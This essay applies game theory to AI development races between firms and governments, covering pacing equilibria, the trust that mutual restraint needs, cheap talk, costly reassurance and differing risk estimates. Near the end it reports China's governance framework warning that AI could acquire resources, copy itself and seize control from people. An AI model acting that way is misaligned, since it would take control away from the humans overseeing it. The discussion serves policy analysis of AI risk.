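Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar result for firms that can stop but never restart, where only further progress is dangerous. Suppose another year of progress would raise a firm's profit by 20% if its rival had stopped at the same level, while the risk of disaster rises each year. Once the risk reaches 20% a year, a firm whose rival has stopped would stop too. Each firm therefore knows that its rival will follow if it stops, so the race goes no further in any equilibrium. The race still goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it. The argument requires each firm to see at once when the other stops and to be sure that the other is rational.

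### A worked case

When α is 2, β is 1 and g is 1/2, the cutoffs in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* are 0.5 and 1. Suppose also that the hazard is constant above the safety level and that the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, as in several of the paper's examples. The table shows the value of each outcome, as a multiple of current profit, if both firms had to choose once between pacing forever and racing forever.

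| Hazard | T | R | P | S | Game with a single choice | Can pacing last if rivals respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.571 | 0.400 | 0.444 | 0.308 | Deadlock | No |
| 0.75 | 0.444 | 0.400 | 0.364 | 0.267 | Prisoner's dilemma | Yes |
| 1.25 | 0.364 | 0.400 | 0.308 | 0.235 | Stag hunt | Yes |

The middle row matters most. T is higher than R there, so each firm would race if they chose only once. But a firm gets T only if its rival keeps pacing forever. If the rival sees the breach and races too, the firm that cheated ends up with P, which is lower than R. When rivals can respond at once, R therefore only has to be higher than P to sustain pacing. The danger need not be great enough to make R higher than T as well, which a stag hunt requires.

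This does not remove the need for trust. In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, and a leader with a small lead is exactly level with safety. If the leader paces, its rival soon catches up. Pacing is worth about 0.370 to the leader if the rival then paces too, but only 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. Racing from the start is worth 0.345. The leader should therefore pace only if it expects the rival to do the same after catching up.

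The cutoffs depend on how fast profits grow. The model's unit of time has no set length. If it is ten years, a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by about 20%, and the cutoffs are hazards of roughly 5% and 10% a year. If it is one year, a year of full-speed progress multiplies that profit about sevenfold, and the lower cutoff is a 39% chance of disaster within the year. Firms in a fast-growing industry will therefore run much greater risks before restraint is in their interest.

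### Safety progress, patience and late starts

When safety progresses faster, firms do not have to slow down as much to pace themselves. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster progress also makes a race less dangerous, since the firms pull away from safety more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh show that this second effect never outweighs the first as long as each extra step above safety adds no more to the hazard than the step before. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above safety, the racing equilibrium can survive even with g almost at 1.

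Patience favours pacing if the hazard grows during a race, because a patient firm cares more about the dangerous years at the end. In the example with an effective hazard of 0.9, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 1.5 raises the effective hazard to about 1.26, which is above the upper cutoff. If the hazard is constant, patience does not change the cutoffs.

Both firms may still race on if they are already far above the safety level. While they wait for safety to catch up, they lose growth and still face danger from their existing systems. In the worked case, with a constant hazard of 0.75, two evenly matched firms prefer waiting to racing only if safety will catch up within 0.085 units of time, or about ten months if the unit is ten years. A leader that waits also gives up its lead, and sometimes does best to race a little further before pausing. Two firms that would have kept an agreement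 at the safety level can therefore find, after a few years of racing, that the agreement is no longer worth making.

### The threat of a renewed race

Firms can also base their choices on what has happened before. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms starting level with safety can then pace forever if and only if each would always rather pace together than race together. The firms again sustain this with a grim trigger, the threat of a permanent race. The result holds for many kinds of profit function and for firms that differ from each other.

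The threat works only if a firm would carry it out, so Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard never rises above (1 − g)α. Above that level, a firm might prefer to slow down rather than punish its rival with an endless race. A greater hazard therefore makes restraint more attractive but can make this threat less believable.

Under a grim trigger, a single false alarm would also start a permanent race. In the main theorem's pacing equilibrium, however, a firm that gets slightly ahead waits while the other races to draw level, and then both go back to pacing. In both cases, firms have to see what their rivals are doing, and Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when new models come to light only after a delay.

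### From firms to states

Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms, and say only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Some differences between firms and states support extending the results to states, while others count against it.

A disaster in the model costs a firm its future profits and nothing else. A government that cares about its people would lose far more. Suppose the hazard is constant, and a disaster does extra harm equal to m times the value of pacing for ever. The hazard above which pacing together beats racing together is then:

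(1 − g)(α − β) / (1 + m)

In the worked example, setting m to 9 lowers this cutoff from 0.5 to 0.05. Governments that fear extinction could therefore prefer mutual restraint at levels of danger where profit-seeking firms would still race.

Rivalry also has a different effect here than in *Racing to the Precipice*, where more enmity always makes the race more dangerous. If β rises from 1 to 1.8 because each side minds the other's progress more, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Bitter rivals gain little from advancing together, so they have more reason to want an agreement to stop. But the agreement is no easier to reach, because the upper cutoff is still 1 and racing is an equilibrium at the same hazards as before.

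The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* fits states least well if one of them can win the race outright. Profit in the model rises smoothly with capability, so a firm that cheats always has a rival who can respond. If superintelligence brought the decisive advantage that Katzke and Futerman describe, the first state to build it would not have to fear a renewed race. The RAND model is closer to that situation because AGI ends the game. In that model, the threat of a renewed race deters cheating only if the other country is likely to discover the breach before AGI arrives.

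### When waiting brings knowledge

A state that waits may learn how to use a dangerous technology safely. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that gain knowledge at random over time, and full knowledge makes the technology safe. Until then, each state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A state gets 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, where e measures enmity and is less than 1. If there is a disaster, both states get −1.

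Suppose the states are evenly matched and each has a weaker version with a 19% chance of winning the contest at once and a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If both wait until one of them has mastered the technology, each has an even chance of losing and an expected payoff of −e/2. Deploying the weaker version now is better than waiting if e is above 0.1. With a 5% chance of disaster and a 15% chance of winning, deploying is better only if e is above 0.5.

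Stafford and colleagues find that when neither state has a strong reason to wait or to deploy, each will hold back from riskier versions of the technology only if it expects the other to do so, which makes the race an assurance game. Their main results assume that the states reach the safest equilibrium available, so a real race could go worse.

Even then, safety research can backfire. In one example, e is 0.3 and one state is ahead of the other. If the most powerful versions have a 21% chance of causing a disaster, both states wait at first, and they deploy only weaker versions if the laggard catches up. If research cuts that chance to 16%, both deploy their most powerful versions at every stage, and a disaster becomes more likely overall. This is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's result about faster safety progress, because progress in their model raises the capability that firms can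 reach without any danger, whereas here it makes a dangerous option slightly less dangerous.

A state that has fallen behind can be the greatest threat. A state far behind waits because it has little chance of winning, but one close enough to win by gambling may, if enmity is high, deploy an AI system it barely understands. It would have been more careful had it been level with the leader. The leader may then take more risks itself, to finish before its rival causes a disaster. Tan's "saviour premium" rests on similar reasoning.

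In a laboratory experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired more than 300 participants, who chose in each round between a safe step and an unsafe one that was 1.5 times as long and paid more. Unsafe steps raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players were more likely to choose unsafely after their opponent had done so, and tended to do so more when they were behind. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no clear difference. The finding about falling behind is tentative because the researchers had not planned to test it and it was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people respond to a shared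 risk of catastrophe.

A leader can also give a laggard something to lose. *The IAEA Solution*, another formal model of technology races, describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact is sometimes self-enforcing.

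## How much trust mutual restraint needs

A government in a stag hunt holds back only if it expects its rival to hold back too, so fear of catastrophe is not enough to produce restraint. The confidence it needs depends on what it would lose by guessing wrong.

This example uses the LessWrong model with a safe win (W) worth 1, losing (L) worth −1 and catastrophe (D) worth −10. At a feared risk of 20%, mutual restraint is worth 0 to each side, racing alone −1.2, mutual racing −2 and holding back alone −2.8. A government that trusts a rival who then races ends up 0.8 worse off than if it had also raced (−2.8 instead of −2), while one that races against a rival who was holding back ends up 1.2 worse off than if it had held back too (−1.2 instead of 0).

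### The required confidence

Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth qR + (1 − q)S on average, and racing is worth qT + (1 − q)P. The two are equal when:

q = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

Restraint has the higher expected payoff for a government if it thinks the probability of its rival's restraint is above the required confidence, (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)). P − S is what the government loses by holding back when its rival races, and R − T is what it loses by racing when its rival holds back. In the example, the required confidence is 0.8 / (0.8 + 1.2), or 40%.

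In the LessWrong model, the two costs are:

- Misplaced trust: (1 − p)(W − L)/2
- Misplaced suspicion: p|D| − (1 − p)W

The first is the 50% chance of winning that a side gives up by holding back while its rival races, which counts only if no catastrophe happens. The second is the expected harm from starting a race that nobody else would have started, minus the expected prize. The table gives the required confidence for three values of L.

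| Feared risk | Losing is worth −1 | Losing is worth −5 | Losing is worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| 15% | 57% | 80% | 88% |
| 20% | 40% | 67% | 79% |
| 30% | 23% | 48% | 63% |
| 50% | 10% | 25% | 38% |

The risk threshold is about 9% in all three columns. Just above it, a government barely prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, so even a small doubt about the rival is enough to make it race. A treaty between two governments that each put the risk at 10% would be an equilibrium, but either would abandon it if it saw an 11% chance that the other was cheating. Dario Amodei estimates the risk at 10% to 25%. Across that range, the required confidence that the rival will show restraint falls from 90% to 30% in the first column.

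The formula is simpler for an agreement to go slowly than for one not to build. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, the required confidence is the threshold cost divided by the actual cost. With a threshold of 24 and a shared cost of acceleration of 30, each country would keep the agreement only if it was at least 80% sure the other would too. The cost would have to reach 48, twice the threshold, for 50% confidence to be enough.

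### "Better dead than Red"

Making defeat five times worse doesn't change the risk threshold, so the game remains a stag hunt rather than becoming a prisoner's dilemma. But misplaced trust then does more harm, so at a feared catastrophe risk of 20%, each side must be 67% confident that the other will hold back, up from 40%.

The last column describes an official who thinks defeat by the rival would be as bad as extinction. At a feared risk of 20%, this official would race unless at least 79% sure that the rival was holding back. Someone who took the slogan "Better dead than Red" literally would think defeat even worse than extinction, and would need to be surer still. These results support the warning that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang gave about this attitude.

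Yet the same official would keep an agreement with a rival whose restraint was certain, just as somebody with no particular dread of defeat would. An official who seems indifferent to catastrophe may therefore distrust the rival instead. Outsiders can't easily tell which, since both indifference and distrust lead to racing, but the two call for different remedies. If more evidence that AI is dangerous raised the official's feared risk from 20% to 30%, the required confidence would fall only from 79% to 63%. If something made defeat survivable, so that L rose from −10 to −1, the required confidence would fall to 40% with the feared risk still at 20%. Jervis drew much the same lesson from the debate over the hydrogen bomb.

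This separation between fear of catastrophe and fear of losing holds only for agreements not to build, because fear of losing also raises the level of trust needed for an agreement to go slowly.

### The better bet when nobody knows

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), proposed a way to compare two equilibria when players have no idea which to expect. In a symmetric game with two choices, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its choice is better for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to make either choice. Mutual restraint is therefore risk-dominant when the required confidence is below 50%. In the table's first column, this happens once the feared risk passes about 17%. The threshold rises to about 29% if losing is worth −5, and to about 39% if losing is worth −10.

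Between 9% and 17%, then, both governments in the first column prefer mutual restraint, but racing is the better bet for a government with no information about its rival. In Harsanyi and Selten's theory, rational players would still choose mutual restraint because it is the better equilibrium for both, and risk dominance matters only when neither equilibrium is better for everyone. Harsanyi later changed his mind and in 1995 proposed using risk dominance alone.

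Experiments suggest that he was roughly right, at least about people who cannot talk to each other. In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) had 70 students play 16 stag hunts in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. Two students who both chose stag always got 90 points each, and two who both chose hare got 60. The payoffs for mismatched choices varied between games, which changed how confident a student had to be that their partner would choose stag for stag to be the better choice. The table groups the games into fours and gives the average share of students who chose stag.

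| Required confidence | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| 24% to 38% | 81% | 95% |
| 40% to 47% | 67% | 65% |
| 53% to 67% | 48% | 21% |
| 80% to 91% | 48% | 23% |

With practice, most students chose stag when it was clearly the better choice and stopped choosing it when it was not. In the games near the middle, the outcome depended heavily on which students were in the session. In one game with a required confidence of 43%, more than 90% of students in one session ended up choosing stag, compared with fewer than 20% in another.

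The first round may be a closer match for two governments, which will not get 15 attempts. Players were more trusting in that round, but both players in a pair have to trust each other at the same time. If 48% of players choose stag, both players in a random pair will choose it about 23% of the time. Even if 81% choose it, about a third of pairs would include at least one player who doesn't.

Risk dominance predicts people's choices less well when they play one game at a time. Dal Bó and colleagues also collected data on 970 people from eight earlier experiments, in which hare was risk-dominant in 14 of the 18 versions of the game. By the eighth round, the share choosing stag in versions where risk dominance did not favour it ranged from zero to 90%. The researchers then had new groups play only one of their own 16 games, with a required confidence of 62%. Many more people chose stag than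 when the game was played alongside the others, and the researchers could not establish why. Paying people in lottery tickets, which is meant to remove the influence of their attitudes to risk, made no clear difference.

Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) compared three games that differed in how much a player lost by making the worse choice. In all three, stag was the better choice only if a player was more than 80% confident that the other would choose it. Sixty-four people played each version for 75 rounds. Groups settled on hare when the loss was largest, but some reached stag when it was smaller. If this result applied to AI, where a wrong choice could be catastrophic, mutual restraint would be less likely. However, Dubois, Willinger and Van Nguyen, in *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, found that the size of the loss had no effect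 once they held constant how risky stag was relative to hare. Relative riskiness itself had a large effect.

### How small doubts spread

A government may trust its rival's good faith completely and still be unsure how dangerous the rival thinks AI is. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) showed that even slight uncertainty of this kind can push players to the risk-dominant choice.

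Suppose each government estimates the risk of catastrophe with a small error and cannot see the other's estimate. If losing is worth −1, a government whose estimate is below 9.1% will race whatever it expects its rival to do. A government whose estimate is just above 9.1% will hold back only if it is almost certain that its rival will too. But the rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, and if it is lower, it may well be below 9.1%, in which case the rival will race. The government therefore cannot be almost certain of its rival's restraint, so it races.

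A government with a slightly higher estimate knows that a rival just above the threshold will race too. This makes restraint riskier than the threshold alone would suggest, so it races as well. The same reasoning applies to each higher estimate in turn. It stops where restraint requires 50% confidence, because a government always sees roughly an even chance that its rival's estimate is lower than its own. That point is a feared risk of 17%, where restraint becomes risk-dominant. Smaller errors in the estimates make the steps shorter but don't stop the process. If losing is worth −5, the process continues to 29%.

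Two governments might both put the risk of catastrophe at 15%, and each might be willing to keep an agreement if it were sure the other would. They could still end up racing because neither knows exactly what the other believes.

Above 17%, the matching argument for restraint has to start from a level of danger at which a government would hold back even if its rival raced. The LessWrong model has no such level short of certain catastrophe, because in that model a second racer adds no risk. Private estimates can therefore rule out restraint below 17% but cannot guarantee it above. If a second racer does add enough danger, the argument also works downward from such a level, and governments hold back wherever restraint is risk-dominant.

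All this takes a great deal of reasoning about other people's reasoning, which people seldom do in experiments. Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007), in *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games*, tested a version that needed only four steps of it. A safe choice earned between 50 and 90 points, and a risky choice earned 80 if both players made it and nothing otherwise. Each player had only a private clue to the safe payoff. After 50 rounds, the safe choice was more common, as the theory predicts. Over the whole experiment, players whose clue narrowed the safe payoff to 50 or 60 made the risky choice 33% of the time, while players who knew it was exactly 50 did so 62% of the time.

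But the players' written comments suggested they had learned from being let down rather than from working through the steps. When Cabrales and colleagues reduced the payoff difference between the two choices, some groups still hadn't settled on the safe choice after 50 rounds.

A later experiment contradicted the theory. In *When less information is good enough*, Van Huyck, Viriyavipart and Brown (2018) had groups of eight play 100 rounds in which a risky choice paid 500 for each partner who also made it and 100 for each who did not. The safe payoff changed from round to round. Under the theory, players with private clues about the safe payoff should take the risk only while it is below 300. Their cut-offs ranged from 289 to 511, and players who knew the exact payoff behaved similarly. Van Huyck and his colleagues suspect that features of their design explain some of this trust. Private doubts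 can destroy an agreement but don't have to, and people's choices seem to depend more on what they have seen the other side do than on the theory's logic.

### What a promise is worth

Robert Aumann (1990) argued that in some stag hunts, rivals cannot reduce their doubts about each other by talking. In his example, both players get 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing, so a player needs to be at least 87.5% confident that the other will hunt stag before doing the same. A player who intends to hunt hare still prefers the other to hunt stag, since that raises the hare hunter's payoff from 7 to 8. Both players therefore have a reason to promise to hunt stag, whatever they intend to do, so the promise carries no information.

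The objection applies fully to AI. A government that plans to race gains if its rival holds back, because it is then sure to finish first. In the example with a 20% risk, the rival's restraint is worth 0.8 to it. A government that plans to race would therefore sign the same treaty as one that plans to comply. Aumann's argument convinced Harsanyi to rely on risk dominance alone.

Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin distinguished two properties that make a promise believable. A promise is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to keep it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants to be believed only when telling the truth. A promise to cooperate has neither property in a prisoner's dilemma and only the first in Aumann's stag hunt. In *Cheap Talk* (1996), they saw the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talking would still help a good deal. A speaker who expects to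 be believed does best by keeping the promise, and a listener who understands this has some reason to believe it.

They gave the example of two firms agreeing to restrict their output. A firm that planned to cheat would make the same offer as an honest one, yet antitrust law still forbids competitors to discuss such agreements. They added that the offer would become self-signalling, meaning that only an honest firm would want to make it, if the punishment left a cheat sufficiently worse off than if the firms had never cooperated. A promise about AI might become more believable in the same way if a betrayed government would race more recklessly than one that had never had an agreement.

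Farrell had also suggested that Aumann's criticism is compelling if people decide what to do before sending a message, but less clearly so if they send the message first. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both orders with students in Barcelona, using stag hunts in which the required confidence was between 67% and 87.5%. One player in each pair could send a written statement of intent.

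Without messages, both players made the cooperative choice 16% of the time. When the sender wrote the message and then chose, they did so 86% of the time. When the sender had to choose before writing, they did so 38% of the time, and results varied widely between groups. In one group, nobody who promised to cooperate had reason to regret it, while in another almost no such promise led both players to cooperate. A government that opens talks after starting a secret programme is closer to the sender who had to choose before writing.

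Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma as a check. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time but kept only about one promise in eight. Talk therefore worked in the stag hunts partly because the payoffs gave students a reason to do what they had said, and not only because they disliked lying.

Other results are less encouraging. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports an experiment in which both players could announce their intentions before playing one of two games. In the first, a player who chose the safe option got the same payoff whatever the other did, and so had no reason to mislead anyone. Announcements raised the share of pairs who both cooperated from 2% to 70%. In the second, which had Aumann's structure, a player who chose the safe option did better if the other cooperated, and so had a reason to promise cooperation falsely. Announcements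 raised the share only from 5.5% to 18.5% in this game, and fewer than half of players cooperated even after both had said they would.

Talking also made betrayal more common in the second game. The share of pairs making mismatched choices, which left one player with nothing, rose from 27% without messages to 47% with them. An agreement that persuades only one side can leave that side worse off than open hostility would.

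When Charness ran the second Manchester game in Barcelona with messages from only one player, both players cooperated in 84% of pairs. The difference from Manchester might come from having one speaker instead of two, from handwritten rather than typed messages, or from having different students. The two countries that lead in AI would both be speaking, as the players did in Manchester, but their diplomats could say much more than one sentence.

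*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2002) compared the effect of messages with the effect of seeing what a partner had done in the previous round, using a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a game of chicken. Messages worked better in games whose payoffs made them believable, and observation worked better in the others.

### Reassurance that costs something

A state can show that it is trustworthy before any agreement exists by making a concession that an untrustworthy state would be unwilling to make. The political scientist Andrew Kydd set out the theory in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). In his account, a trustworthy state wants to cooperate as long as the other does, an untrustworthy one wants to exploit the other's cooperation, and neither knows which kind it faces. The concession has to be large enough that an untrustworthy state won't make it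 just to put the other off guard, but small enough that a trustworthy state will risk being taken advantage of.

Kydd's main case is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops, without waiting for the West to do the same. A government that still hoped to dominate Europe would probably not have given up so much, and Kydd argues that concessions like this changed Western minds when declarations of peaceful intent had not.

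The LessWrong model can show how large such a gesture would have to be. Suppose a government's rival will hold back if it sees a convincing gesture and will race otherwise. A government that fears a 20% risk would keep an agreement, so the gesture takes it from mutual racing, worth −2, to mutual restraint, worth 0. It would give up as much as 2 to make the gesture. A government that fears only a 5% risk would cheat, so the gesture takes it from mutual racing, worth −0.5, to racing alone, worth 0.45. It would give up as much as 0.95. A gesture that requires giving up more than 0.95 but less than 2 therefore shows that a government is sincere.

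If losing is worth −5, the cheat would sacrifice up to 2.85 and the sincere government up to 3.6. A gesture that sacrifices 1.5 would have been convincing before, but it no longer shows sincerity, because a cheat would also give up that much to get its rival out of the race. Fear of defeat therefore makes a government harder to reassure and increases the sacrifice needed to give reassurance.

Rendall and colleagues urge the United States to work on AI safety both alone and with China. The work it does alone could reassure China to the extent that this work slows American progress. By Kydd's reasoning, research that makes American systems more reliable would reassure nobody, because it would be just as useful to a government bent on winning. Stopping a large training run would be a much greater sacrifice, particularly for a country with a narrow lead. But the other side has to be able to see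 the sacrifice. Western governments could count tanks leaving Eastern Europe, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

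## When the rivals judge the risk differently

Two governments can disagree about how dangerous the same technology is. If one is unworried enough, the game is not a stag hunt, no matter how frightened the other is and even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

### One unworried rival

Let a safe win (W) again be worth 1, losing (L) −1 and catastrophe (D) −10, and suppose a second racer adds no danger. The risk threshold is then about 9%. One government estimates the risk at 20% and its rival estimates it at 5%. Each cell gives the more worried government's payoff first, and each government's payoffs are based on its own estimate.

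| | Unworried side holds back | Unworried side races |
|---|---|---|
| **Worried side holds back** | 0, 0 | −2.8, 0.45 |
| **Worried side races** | −1.2, −1.45 | −2, −0.5 |

The unworried government races whatever it expects its rival to do, because racing gets it 0.45 instead of 0 if the rival holds back and −0.5 instead of −1.45 if the rival races. The worried government would hold back if its rival did, but against a racing rival it gets −2 for racing and −2.8 for holding back. It therefore races too, and the only equilibrium is for both to race.

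Making the worried government more afraid would not change the outcome. Even if it put the risk at 50%, mutual racing would be worth −5 to it and holding back alone −5.5, so it would still race if it expected its rival to. The outcome can change only if the unworried government's estimate rises above 9%.

Disagreement does much less harm when both estimates are above the threshold. If one government puts the risk at 10% and the other at 50%, they are still in a stag hunt, though the first needs to be 90% confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same, while the second needs to be only 10% confident.

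If a second racer added a lot of danger, a badly frightened government might hold back alone, leaving an unworried rival to race unopposed. Governments could therefore gain by seeming less afraid than they are.

The worried government thinks its rival is wrong to value racing alone at 0.45, and puts the true value to the rival at −1.2. Better evidence might change the rival's mind. Reliable detection might also secure restraint, because even the unworried government prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. Otherwise, the worried government could offer a concession in exchange for restraint. It gains 2 by moving from mutual racing to mutual restraint, and its rival gives up only 0.45 by not racing alone, so a concession worth somewhat more than 0.45 would benefit both. But a government that expects concessions has another reason to hide its fears.

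### Suspicion between two worried governments

Governments can't see each other's estimates of the risk. A government that puts the risk at 20% needs to be 40% confident that its rival will hold back, so it will race if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the rival is unworried.

A government may race even if it knows that its rival is worried. Suppose Washington and Beijing both fear a 20% risk of catastrophe, and Washington knows that Beijing does. But Washington sees a 65% chance that Beijing thinks the Americans are unworried. If Beijing does think so, it will race in self-defence. Washington can therefore be at most 35% confident that Beijing will hold back, so it races.

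The essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that hedging that one side considers reasonable can look like aggression to the other. It adds that even within one government, military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders understand the uncertainties differently. A rival that hears all of them has to guess whose view will decide policy.

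### How a few committed racers unravel restraint

In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström use a model to work out how far such suspicion can spread. Two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, each gets 0. A government that builds pays a cost c, and gains an advantage µ (mu) if its rival doesn't build. A government that holds back while its rival builds loses d.

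The cost c covers political and moral costs as well as money. Each government knows its own c but not its rival's, and the two are independent. Even the highest possible cost is below d, so building is always the best reply to building. A government whose cost is below µ is a committed racer, meaning it builds even if its rival holds back. Every other government wants to hold back if its rival does.

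Suppose d is 10, µ is 0.05 and c is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5. Only 1% of governments are then committed racers. If r is the probability that the rival builds, a government does better by building when:

c < (1 − r)µ + rd

Committed racers build whatever happens, so r is at least 1%. Building is then better for the 3% of governments whose cost is below 0.15. That raises the minimum r to 3%, which makes building better for governments with costs up to 0.35. The table shows the remaining steps.

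| Step | Share of governments that build |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 6 | 62% |
| 7 | 100% |

Every government builds, even those that find building most costly and are 99% sure their rival is not a committed racer. Making committed racers rarer adds steps but does not change the result, as long as some exist.

Whether restraint unravels completely depends on how costs are spread across governments. Let F(c) be the share of governments with a cost of c or less. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is certain if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c, which they call the multiplier condition. In the example, F(c) × d is 2c, so the condition holds. If it fails, some governments can hold back, provided µ is small enough. Suppose 1% are committed racers as before, but the other 99% have costs between 4 and 5. A government with a cost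 of 4 builds only if it sees about a 40% chance that its rival will, so a 1% chance of facing a committed racer isn't enough to make it build. For restraint to unravel, there must also be governments with costs in between, each a little less eager to build than the last.

AI doesn't fit this model exactly. In the model, a government loses c by building whether or not its rival builds, whereas if a rival races anyway, the shared danger of AI is there whether or not the government races too. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that their results might not carry over to other kinds of payoffs. But the same reasoning works with the payoffs used for the 20% and 5% governments. If each government's feared risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 9% to 14%, only about 2% of governments are below the threshold, yet the share that races grows to 5%, 10%, 20%, 43% and then 100%. If the range is 8% to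 28%, more than 5% are below the threshold, but the process stops once 10% are racing, because most of the others fear catastrophe enough to hold back despite that much doubt about their rival.

Governments in this model are unsure of each other's preferences, whereas players in Carlsson and van Damme's theory are unsure of a fact that affects them all, such as how dangerous AI is. An AI race probably involves both kinds of uncertainty.

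But the process depends on each government being unsure of the other's cost. If everyone knew that one government's cost was above about 0.15 in the first example, that government could hold back, and so could any rival that was not a committed racer. The rival would have no reason to fear that government, which would face only a 1% chance of meeting a committed racer. One government might therefore be able to stop the process by proving that it is reluctant to race.

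### When talks prevent the race

Talking seems useless at first because, as Aumann argued, every government wants its rival to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself. Baliga and Sjöström show that an arms race would still be certain under the most obvious arrangement, in which reluctant governments call themselves doves and eager ones call themselves hawks.

They found a stranger arrangement that works. It has three groups:

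- *Very tough* governments, which include all the committed racers, say they are doves and then build.
- *Fairly tough* governments say they are hawks. They hold back if the rival also says it is a hawk, and build otherwise.
- *Normal* governments, which find building most costly, say they are doves. They hold back if the rival also says it is a dove, and build otherwise.

Fairly tough governments care most about matching what their rival does. Calling themselves hawks gets them into more arms races, but they then know what the rival will do: another hawk will hold back and a dove will build. Normal governments would rather avoid arms races and accept some risk of betrayal. Very tough governments pose as doves because they gain the most from a disarmed rival.

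The chain breaks because the hawks admit to being hawks. A few of those who still claim to be doves are very tough, but the rest are reluctant enough to arm that a few impostors don't make them panic.

In the example with 1% committed racers, Baliga and Sjöström's equations imply that about 7% of governments are very tough, 11% fairly tough and 81% normal. Both sides hold back in about 68% of pairings when they can talk, and in none when they cannot. If only 0.1% are committed racers, the figure with talks is 88%. But in about 12% of pairings in the 1% example, a very tough government builds against a normal one that trusted it only because they had talked. Talks are also not guaranteed to help, because there is still an equilibrium in which governments ignore each other's messages.

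Baliga and Sjöström find historical examples of each group. In 1913 Winston Churchill sincerely proposed that Britain and Germany suspend battleship building, but Germany responded hawkishly. In 1935 Hitler signed an accord limiting the German fleet to 35% of Britain's, which he did not intend to respect. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" but later concluded successful arms control agreements with it.

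All this depends on committed racers being rare. Baliga and Sjöström say that talk doesn't help when the players know they are in a prisoner's dilemma, or when the advantage of moving first is large. Governments that expect superintelligence to bring lasting dominance, and think the danger is small, would be committed racers. If many governments think this way, negotiators cannot rely on talk.

### Learning how close the race is

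A government may also misjudge its rival's strength. Openness about capabilities can correct this mistake. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that such openness usually makes a race safer, though not when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

The test results most likely to convince an unworried government that an AI system is dangerous would probably also show it how capable the system is. If a small lead would decide the race, the news that the two sides are close could undo the benefit of convincing it.

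### The most optimistic party builds

Restraint works only if everyone able to build the dangerous system holds back, so the lowest estimate of the risk can matter more than the average. Suppose the true risk is well above the threshold, but each party has a 10% chance of underestimating it so badly that the party races. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one party races is 19% with two parties, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. The party that builds first is also likely to have made an unusually large error, so its confidence is poor evidence that building is safe.

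The effect is weaker when the parties read the same research, because they will make some of the same errors. The optimist is also sometimes right. If the true risk is 1%, the cautious parties would be giving up a prize worth having with these payoffs. A government that is alone in wanting to build has good reason to recheck its estimate, though it may find no error.

The heads of AI companies don't fit the simplest version of this story. Tan's saviour premium can explain why Dario Amodei builds frontier systems even though he gives one of the higher estimates of the risk. Such people are selected for optimism about their own projects, and if five developers each believe theirs is the safest, at least four are wrong.

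### What the two governments have said

Governments seldom quantify the risk in official statements, so outsiders have to infer from the wording whether a government's estimate is above or below any threshold.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from people. The committee's September 2025 revision made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

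Diplomatic language was blander at first. In May 2026 Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that China and the United States would hold a dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes him on development, governance and the progress of civilisation, with no mention of danger.

Xi Jinping was more direct in the autumn. At the White House on 24 September, he told Donald Trump that the two countries should maintain human control over AI, exchange views on its risks and benefits, and work together against misuse, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for coordination to guard against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", as Xinhua reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer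 China-U.S. relations* (2026).

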